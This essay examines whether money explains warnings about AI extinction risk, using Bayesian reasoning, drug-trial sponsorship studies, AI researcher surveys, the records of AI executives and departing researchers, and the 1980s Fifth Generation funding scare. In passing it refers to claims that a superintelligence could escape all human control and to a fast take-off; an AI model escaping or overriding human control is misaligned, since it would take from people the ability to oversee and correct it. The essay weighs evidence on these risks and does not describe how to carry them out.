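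The paid speaker's warning still raises Anna's estimate of the danger slightly, from 10 per cent to 12. If he were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, she would stay at 10. His warning could lower her estimate only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which seems unlikely. So "he is paid to say that" can be a good reason for Anna to ignore the warning, but not to think the danger is smaller than she did before. She should also notice if he stops warning. A safety charity that announced the danger had passed would be speaking against its interest, and in this example its failure to warn would lower her estimate to 3 per cent.

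The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which nobody has measured for real speakers. If the paid speaker raised a false alarm in 40 per cent of harmless cases rather than 80, his warning would bring Anna's estimate to 21 per cent. She also may not know which row of the table to use. A critic who thinks warnings sell AI would put Dario Amodei in the second row, while someone who thinks they invite lawsuits and bans would put him in the third. Whether a researcher who resigns belongs in the third row depends on what she actually gave up.

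### Ten speakers and one funder

A second speaker with no stake, who had worked the matter out for himself, would raise Anna's belief from 47 per cent to 88. If he had merely repeated what the first one said, she should stay at 47. Goldman shows why with a standard piece of probability. The strength of two warnings together is the product of two ratios:

(how often A warns if the risk is serious ÷ how often A warns if it is not) × (how often B joins A if the risk is serious ÷ how often B joins A if it is not)

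For the first speaker with no stake, the first ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. If B agrees with A 80 per cent of the time whether or not the risk is serious, the second ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The ratio would also be 1 if he agreed only 40 per cent of the time in both cases, so B doesn't have to be a slavish follower. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

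A funder can have the same effect without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose 1,000 honest researchers, who have no stake and formed their opinions separately, warn at the rates in the first row of the table. About 800 of them will warn if the risk is serious, and about 100 if it isn't. A foundation looking for ten who warn will easily find them in either case. When Anna hears that all ten of its grant-holders are worried, she has learned nothing about the risk and should stay at 10 per cent. If she had picked ten of the 1,000 at random, she could have expected about eight warnings if the risk is serious and one if it isn't, so the number of warnings would have told her a great deal.

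Real foundations don't choose this strictly, and some of the people they fund disagree sharply with one another. Goldman would also give some weight to a grant-holder who had examined the case critically and would have dropped it if it had failed. But this kind of selection can happen without money, because people choose their own careers. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* reports that 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards the existence of God, compared with 16 per cent of all philosophers in the same survey.

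### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured the effect of a sponsor's interest. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and there are thousands of them to compare. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

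Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined such comparisons from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials. The review reports its findings as risk ratios, which divide how often something happened in company-sponsored studies by how often it happened in the others.

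Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report results that favoured the sponsor's product. If 60 out of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 out of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often, so some of the sponsored papers probably made their findings sound better than they were.

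In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias. But the review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It describes findings about harmful side effects as similar in both groups, though only four papers covered them. The true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93, so there could be a large difference in either direction.

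A ratio of 1.27 doesn't mean that 27 per cent of sponsored trials are wrong. Anna couldn't put it in her table either, because she would need to know how often a sponsor reports success for a drug that doesn't work. Without cheating, a company that tested only its most promising drugs would have more successes than a university.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs she studied, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. She also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker ones to compare them with, so comparisons that don't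 match the drugs are misleading.

Selective publication accounted for most of the 49 per cent. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and when Oostrom added the unpublished trials, the sponsor's advantage shrank. The patients and doses were much the same whoever paid. Lundh and colleagues likewise found that the standard checks of a trial's methods couldn't explain the bias. Sponsored studies even did better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment.

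The advice to judge the argument and forget the speaker works less well when evidence may have been withheld. A doctor who read every published trial of a drug might find nothing wrong with any of them and still overrate it, because the failed trials were never published. Knowing who paid for the trials would have given him a reason to suspect this, which careful reading could not. The same could happen if a safety researcher published three alarming experiments and shelved two reassuring ones, or if an AI company did the opposite. Withholding is less of a problem for philosophical arguments about superintelligence, since anyone can think of a missing objection and publish it. An AI company's private test results are much more like the unpublished trials.

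Even in medicine, money doesn't always bias results in the funder's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combines animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol, and the studies without industry money found the larger benefits. The sponsored papers were still somewhat more likely to draw favourable conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance.

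The evidence doesn't support ignoring sponsored work either. Oostrom estimates that removing the effect of sponsorship would cut a sponsored drug's lead over the others in its trial by about half. A doctor who ignored every sponsored trial would also ignore the half of that lead that sponsorship doesn't explain.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Oostrom could measure the bias because different funders had tested the same pills, but nobody can have laboratories with opposing views of the risk test the same superintelligence and compare their results. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

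So nobody can use the medical figures to work out how much to discount a forecast of extinction. But this doesn't help critics who want to dismiss the forecasts, because nobody can run a trial of the claim that superintelligence will be harmless either. The lack of a trial is also a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the less a listener can check, the more she has to rely on other people's word and the more their motives should matter to her.

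Some of the forecasters' claims can eventually be checked. Goldman gives the example of a claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only specialists could tell whether this was right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people who know no astronomy have a good reason to trust her next one.

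People who warn about superintelligence also have a short track record. The attack on Hugging Face counts in their favour, and I. J. Good's failed forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 counts against him. But being right about how today's agents behave is only weak evidence of being right about a machine far cleverer than any person.

Critics can sometimes fault a forecast before anyone knows how it turned out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that in the early or mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident of a "fast take-off", a sudden jump from modest AI to superintelligence. The arguments for it had significant gaps at the time, and a number of readers moved towards expecting slower progress after people published the case for it. This criticism of the reasoning would hold even if a fast take-off happened next year.

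A listener can judge the claim that a superintelligence would escape all human control only by the arguments and the people making them, many of whom have something to gain or lose. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether laypeople are in a hopeless position when every expert may be biased, and suggests that this is often their position. Leading medical journals adopted a partial remedy in 2005, when they began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. Oostrom found that the sponsor's advantage was smaller afterwards. Foundations and AI companies could similarly ask the people they pay to write down, with dates, what they expect AI systems to do over the next few years if the danger is real and if it isn't, and to publish the results either way.

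## Whether the concern came before the money and varies with who pays

If money produced the warnings about superintelligence, they should have begun after the money arrived, and people who earn a living from AI or AI safety should worry more than those who don't. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in October 2026 that both predictions fail. Alexander comes from the same online community as Yudkowsky, so he isn't a neutral judge, but others can check the dates and surveys he relies on.

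### The early record

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Nobody earned a living by worrying about this until roughly half a century later. Turing worked on one of the first computers, so he had some reason to make machines sound impressive, but nothing to gain from saying they would take over.

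I. J. Good's record is less clear, because in 1965 he argued for building a superintelligent machine. He recorded his change of mind in 1998, when he was 81 and writing a note for an award rather than applying for a grant.

The dates matter more for the people who have since run AI companies, because critics accuse them of warning for profit.

| Speaker | Early warning | Earliest stake in AI | AI company he helped found |
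|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | October 2013 | a job at the Chinese search company Baidu, 2014 | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Elon Musk | 2014 | investments in DeepMind and Vicarious, by early 2014 | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, from 2014 | OpenAI, December 2015 |

As evidence of Amodei's early concern, Alexander cites a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a discussion between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others about how to respond to the risk. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time. The record shows that he took the danger seriously enough to discuss it at length, but it is weaker evidence of how likely he thought a disaster was.

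By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI, where he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety and feared a race in which companies would neglect it. He had a stake in saying so, since safety was his job. But his remedy looked much like the one he published in September 2026. He hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't understand how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" This is one side's memory of a disagreement. If it is accurate, the colleague most focused on money saw no commercial use for the plan, and Amodei can't have invented it for Anthropic's share sale nine years later.

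Musk had already invested in two AI companies when he called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, although Alexander says he had no business ventures in AI at that point. He told CNBC that June that he had invested in Vicarious to keep an eye on the technology, not to make a profit. Still, he was asking for regulators to oversee the industry, which would hardly have raised the value of an AI start-up. His fear also came before the $10 million of his own money that he gave to AI safety after a conference in Puerto Rico.

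Altman's early warning is the least convincing of the three. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that governments should regulate it. But he started OpenAI only ten months later, so he may already have been thinking about a company. He also wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which someone planning to start an AI company might also have written. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime there will be great companies", though some people say he was joking.

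Altman's warnings don't seem to have grown stronger as he got richer. His sentence from 2015 is at least as strong as the statement he signed in 2023, when OpenAI was already worth billions. If money had gradually increased his fears, the later statement should have been more alarming.

These dates show that Anthropic and OpenAI's money didn't give the three men the idea, but they can't rule out funding selection. Someone who thinks a technology is powerful enough to end the world has more reason than most people to start a company that builds it, and investors may prefer a founder who believes this. The industry's leaders would then be unusually worried, and all of them could cite old documents as evidence of their sincerity. Alexander also chose famous examples. A fairer test would look up when each AI executive who has warned of extinction first did so, including little-known executives.

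An executive can also sincerely hold a belief for years but voice it more often when doing so is profitable. To detect this, a researcher could count each executive's warnings by month and check whether they cluster before the company raises money. Altman's 2015 essay doesn't show why he chose to repeat its message in a particular week of 2026.

Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, partly passes the same test. In 2019, years before he founded his present company, he argued that intelligent machines wouldn't want to dominate anyone. But he was working for Facebook at the time, so his record doesn't show that he held the view before he had a stake in AI.

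### What AI researchers think

Most AI researchers don't run companies or write about extinction. AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but collected the answers in December 2024, before the rapid progress and alarm of 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its main question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median, or middle, answer was 10 per cent.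 The mean was 18.3 per cent because some people gave very high numbers.

AI Impacts also wrote two narrower versions of the question, one limited to people's inability to control advanced AI and the other to the next 100 years, and gave each respondent one of the three at random. Across all three, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

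The table compares the four surveys. Its last column gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or something as bad | Even chance that machines can do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
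| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of the respondents in that survey also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. Many of them therefore doubted the central argument for the danger but still didn't put the chance of disaster near zero.

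Opinion moved less between the last two surveys than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few respondents change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The mean answer to the main question that year was 16.2 per cent, only about two points lower than in 2024.

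Donors gave far more to AI safety in 2022 than in 2016, but the survey's median stayed at 5 per cent and rose only after ChatGPT and its successors had appeared. This suggests that researchers in general were responding to the systems rather than to the donors. But few of them had ever received a safety grant, so the survey can't show whether grants changed the recipients' minds.

### Whether the survey exaggerates the risk

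Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to AI Impacts' survey after the 2023 results came out. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which had supported work on existential risk. It invited about 20,000 people to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, who thinks that safety charities depend on alarm. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to beat humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

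Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey and complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it might happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had, and that the answers therefore come disproportionately from junior researchers and people keen to be heard.

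Grace has answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the method. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people who feared extinction had no obvious reason to reply more often than anyone else. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. The median among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than humans was also 5 per cent. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it, so I don't think activists produced the 2023 result.

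A group that did select itself gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the median estimate before the discussion was between 40 and 60 per cent.

The low response rate matters less than critics think if the question is only whether the concern exists outside the safety charities and AI companies. Even if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation thought the risk was zero, about 760 published AI researchers would still have put it at 10 per cent or more. But they would be only about 4 per cent of those invited, so the survey represents the whole field only if the people who didn't answer are fairly similar to those who did.

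Grace's reply about funders is weaker. She says that AI Impacts has little reason to please them because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying participants in order to reduce bias and then bias the results on purpose. That is a good answer to an accusation of cheating, but the money may have been easy to find because donors liked this kind of survey. A foundation that worries about extinction can have an effect by paying for surveys that ask about it, even if it never changes an answer.

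Researchers' answers depend heavily on the question. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them name their main worry in their own words. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts criticises that survey for its response rate of 4 per cent, but the finding doesn't conflict with AI Impacts' own results, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

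The estimates depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, one of the two narrower versions of the extinction question had a median of 10 per cent, while the broad version had a median of 5. These are inconsistent as probabilities, since extinction from one cause, or within one century, can't be likelier than extinction from any cause at any time. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues told some people the odds of familiar rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the odds of extinction in the same form. This group's answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant a tiny chance would have written 0 or 1 per cent, not 5.

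I would not use the 10 per cent figure to plan anything, but it is good evidence that many AI researchers with no obvious stake in the answer don't dismiss the danger when asked about it. Grace's claim is similarly modest. She says people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried, and that the survey disproves this.

Other surveys give some support, though they measured different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, and they gave 18 of these more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But the study counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written about AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc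 al AI*, about 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. The poll was small and took place a month after heavy news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

### Company staff and everyone else

AI Impacts checked its 2023 answers by employer and found a median of at least 5 per cent both in industry and in universities. This counts against the view that only company employees worry about extinction. It doesn't show that the two groups worry equally, because the median could be 10 per cent in one and 5 in the other. Alexander describes the 1,580 respondents to the later survey as mostly academics with no company affiliation, and concludes that outside experts are "just as concerned" as company staff. The survey shows that outside experts are concerned,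 but not that they are as concerned as company staff, particularly since it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

"Industry" is also a crude category for testing the effect of pay, because it can include people who gain nothing from public fear that AI might kill people, such as a researcher who improves fraud detection at a bank.

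*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some direct evidence of a gap in opinion between researchers at the leading companies and those at universities. It is based on interviews with 25 researchers across the two groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive once AI systems could do AI research. Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so both groups shared the worry.

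Pay could explain that gap, since a company is worth more if its product is about to improve explosively, and its staff often own shares. The companies may also hire people who already expect rapid progress. Or their researchers may know more, because they use models months before anyone outside can. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and 25 people are too few to measure the difference. Krueger, the interviewer, also has a stake in the subject. He runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

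Alexander also cites the three men who shared the Turing Award. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe and run no AI company. LeCun runs one that Alexander values at $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Critics of the warnings would predict the opposite, but three people are a small sample. Hinton also worked for Google until 2023, so he isn't a pure example of an outsider.

People who work for AI companies give very different estimates of the risk of extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists some from September 2026. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or joint slowdown, while Evan Hubinger put it at more than 10 per cent within a decade. These figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so averaging them would be misleading.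 But being paid by an AI company evidently doesn't determine which estimate an employee gives.

Some of these employees accept that outsiders have reason to be suspicious. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with current and former staff of AI companies about the danger. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be wary of her because the company pays her, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

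### People who left

When people give up money or position by what they say or do, that is evidence that they are sincere. Leaving a well-paid job is therefore stronger evidence than answering a survey, which requires no such sacrifice. The strength of the evidence depends on how much a person gave up, and the three best-known people who left such jobs differed greatly in this.

Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. His warning probably lost him little money, since he was 75 when he left Google in 2023, near the end of any career, and already had his Turing Award. But if he is right,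 the work that made him famous was a step towards catastrophe, and few scientists would reach that conclusion because it was convenient.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more money. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. After he had decided, OpenAI said that it wouldn't take shares back from people who refused to sign. He went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI, and says there is about an 80 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. The nonprofit salary could hardly have been his motive, because even on $300,000 a year, which is high for the charities, he would have needed almost seven years to earn $2 million before tax.

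Coxon may have given up even more. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably lost millions of dollars in shares by leaving Anthropic before it went public. He had spent three years on the industry's central work, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

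Other departures are harder to interpret. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. That is a real sacrifice, but Common Dreams groups him with researchers who worry about AI's effects on society, so his departure may be weak evidence of concern about extinction. Alex Turner left the same company in June and publicly backed Coxon in September. By then he had less to lose by speaking, though his old job was working out how to stop AI from killing everyone.

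People who leave can also gain from it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one of Coxon's posts had 24.1 million views within two days, which is more attention than an unknown researcher gets by staying in his job. David Karpf guessed that Coxon would have a job in AI safety within a week, and he may have been right. Fame and a new job offset some of the loss from leaving. For someone with millions in shares, they probably don't offset all of it, unless he is one of those people who care much more about attention than money.

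Some people who leave AI companies move from one financial interest to another. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. He now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety. He may have held the same view throughout, but he is no longer an example of someone who warns without a stake, and a critic would have to look at what he said before the grant.

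The public also hears about only some departures. A researcher who leaves Google because she is bored, or because she decided superintelligence is a fantasy, has little reason to announce it, and newspapers have little reason to cover it. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to raise the alarm, but he doesn't say how many left for other reasons. Without that number, nobody can tell whether working at these companies makes people more afraid or less. Palisade's interviews have the same weakness, as it admits. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety team members are overrepresented. By October it had released 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded.

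## How a threat from Japan opened public budgets for AI, 1981 to 1984

A warning about AI can bring in money even if money didn't cause the warning. In the early 1980s the American and British governments agreed to fund large computer research programmes, partly because they feared that Japan would build intelligent machines first. Hardly any of the officials involved feared the machines themselves, so this warning differed from the one Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Coxon have given. But several of the people who raised the alarm, or used it, later described what they had done, so it is possible to trace how the alarm led to funding.

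In October 1981, at a conference in Tokyo, Japan presented the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason. The project was organised by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which many people credited with Japan's post-war boom. The planners wanted machines that would understand ordinary speech and draw conclusions from large stores of facts. In *The Fifth Generation*, a column for the magazine COMPUTE!, Thornburg (1983) explained that such machines would work through long chains of simple rules, such as "if the boiler is over 400 degrees, turn it down". Large computers at the time could apply at most 100,000 of these rules per second, and the Japanese were aiming for up to a billion.

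Their resources were more modest. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the budget at $500 million and says the plan was for basic research, with no commercial products. The project started with about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japanese computer companies.

### Edward Feigenbaum's campaign

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave an invited keynote at the conference. He had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as those a doctor uses to diagnose an infection. The Japanese had consulted him, and their project drew loosely on his work. In Tokyo he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. Then, Garvey writes, he went home and toured American computer science departments to warn them about it. In the Computer History Museum's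 *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), he recalls giving so many lectures around the country that his doctor told him to travel less.

He could have been sincere in both places, since the better he thought the plan was, the more reason he had to worry about it. But he also stood to gain if the United States decided to match Japan, because it would need people like him. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had funded his work since the mid-1960s, and he had helped found TeKnowledge, a company that built expert systems. TeKnowledge later won contracts from the American programme, though that doesn't show that he gave the lectures to get them.

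In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the most important form of wealth and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to try to dominate the computer industry. They warned that if Japan succeeded, the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted a large national project in response and called it essential to US defence.

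Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he wanted the book to reach people outside the field, including the senators, representatives and officials who would have to pay for AI research. He chose McCorduck as co-writer partly because she would keep it lively, and he remembered reading somewhere that "it's okay to be wrong as long as you're not boring." By his count, the book sold about 500,000 copies, including unauthorised translations. Senator Jeff Bingaman and his staff came to ask him whether the United States was falling behind.

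An interviewer asked Feigenbaum whether the book had helped to start Strategic Computing, DARPA's programme for funding machine intelligence from 1983. He said that it had "a huge influence" and brought congressional staff on board. People tend to remember their own books as influential, so this claim needs checking against the dates.

### What the reviewers made of it

The press mostly accepted the alarm. Thornburg called the book "a call to arms". Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing it for the New York Times on 1 August, thought it made a powerful case and recommended it whether or not the apocalypse it described was real. He also mentioned that some people thought DARPA and several groups of companies had already done enough to put the United States in the race.

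In *Fifth Generation (Book Review)*, written for the Dallas Morning News, Schlossstein (1983) had no such doubts. He put the project at the end of a long list of Japanese successes, from the defeat of China in 1895 to cars, steel and television sets. He dismissed DARPA's work on AI as "a little project", evidently unaware of what it was planning. Schlossstein ran a consulting firm that specialised in the Far East and had a novel about Japan's drive for supremacy in high technology due out that October, so he too had a reason to find the subject urgent.

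The best-informed reviews were hostile. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, also worked at Stanford and had visited the project in Tokyo. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, a draft for the magazine *Reason*, McCarthy (1983) expected the Japanese to succeed in building their parallel computers, which he considered straightforward engineering, but doubted that they would make computers intelligent within ten years. Some of their goals, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked in Tokyo who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

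In explaining the scare, McCarthy also wrote that Western industry was stagnating, journalists had tired of the energy crisis, and editors seemed to want stories about AI every seven years or so. He said Western computer scientists had used the Japanese announcement to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" that made it sound as if only one country's computer industry could survive. In his notes for the review, he wrote more bluntly that journalists like to hold a reader's attention by threatening him with death.

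He disliked a unified government plan because the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted. He wanted funders to judge researchers' unsolicited proposals instead. Having spent his career on common sense, he would probably do better under that arrangement than under a programme devoted to expert systems. But he also gave reasons that readers could assess regardless of his interests. One was that modern microchips came from an approach that the government had declined to fund in 1960.

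Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed the book in the New York Review of Books on 27 October 1983. According to Garvey, he pointed out that leading American researchers had claimed 25 years earlier to be close to achieving what the Japanese now hoped for. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Weizenbaum was saying that nobody, in Japan or elsewhere, knew how to build the machines that Japan was supposedly about to build.

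Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum continued the argument in the magazine's letters pages. Feigenbaum and McCorduck joked that Weizenbaum had compared them with Goebbels and Stalin, and said he had missed that a passage about a robot companion for the elderly was satire. Weizenbaum replied that perhaps the whole book was a joke. He repeated his charges that they had cited nonexistent documents and left out references for views opposed to their own, and complained that their letter had answered neither.

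The exchange appeared in the issue dated 8 December 1983. That same day, Congress approved the money for Strategic Computing and President Reagan signed it into law.

### How DARPA got the money

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted more money because he thought tight budgets in the 1970s had left good researchers and ideas idle. His reasons had little to do with Japan. When DARPA's new director, Robert Cooper, asked his staff for suggestions in 1981, Kahn proposed a major programme of computer research. The proposal reached Cooper that autumn, just as Japan was announcing its own programme.

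The two men presented the idea around the country. Computer scientists were enthusiastic. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, was so worried about Japan that he had been writing to the heads of computer companies and visiting the Pentagon's scientific advisers. Others were less worried but saw that there would be money for everyone. Businessmen were much less enthusiastic, and Cooper concluded that DARPA would have to act without waiting for them.

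Kahn put his first plan in writing in September 1982. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of DARPA's existing spending on computers. He justified the request by writing that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and planned to spend five times as much as the Americans on the basic technology of AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field."

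Cooper privately tried the idea on influential members of Congress and their aides. They liked it, but told him that a request for so much money needed a clear, hard-hitting case. Kahn found it difficult to make one. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper wanted the case to list military uses and give dates for them.

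In his second version, of May 1983, Kahn promised both "Super Intelligent Computers" and help with critical defence problems. He replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the threat, but still described the programme as "a fifth generation activity". Two months earlier, Reagan had announced that he wanted a defence against Soviet missiles. The three main fields of research (microchips, computer design and AI) stayed the same, and none of them depended on which country was the threat.

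Kahn used "super intelligent" to mean something far short of a superintelligence. He warned readers not to imagine a single box that could do everything. His targets included a program that could understand 10,000 spoken words in an office, or 500 in a noisy cockpit, and one that could identify military hardware a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy. These goals were ambitious in 1983, but much more modest than the title suggested.

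Still not satisfied, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan with a small team while Kahn was in hospital that September. The final version, dated 28 October 1983, proposed a reconnaissance vehicle that would drive itself 50 kilometres across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Kahn found it "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the missing timetables only if the plan named no authors.

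To fill in the dates, Kahn asked experts to predict what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough funding. Most of them came from the research community DARPA already supported. He told them to be ambitious but not to promise the impossible. They may all have tried to be honest, but they had an obvious reason to be optimistic. Congress had no comparable group of experts who would gain by being pessimistic.

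The Japanese threat was the programme's strongest selling point in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat. Cooper had asked for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended spending substantially more. Feigenbaum testified to another House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and suggested DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan.

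Cooper didn't share the alarm. He and Kahn had been to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and going in the wrong direction. Cooper later said he had made the trip specifically to collect material for the argument about Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he recalled, and said he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress.

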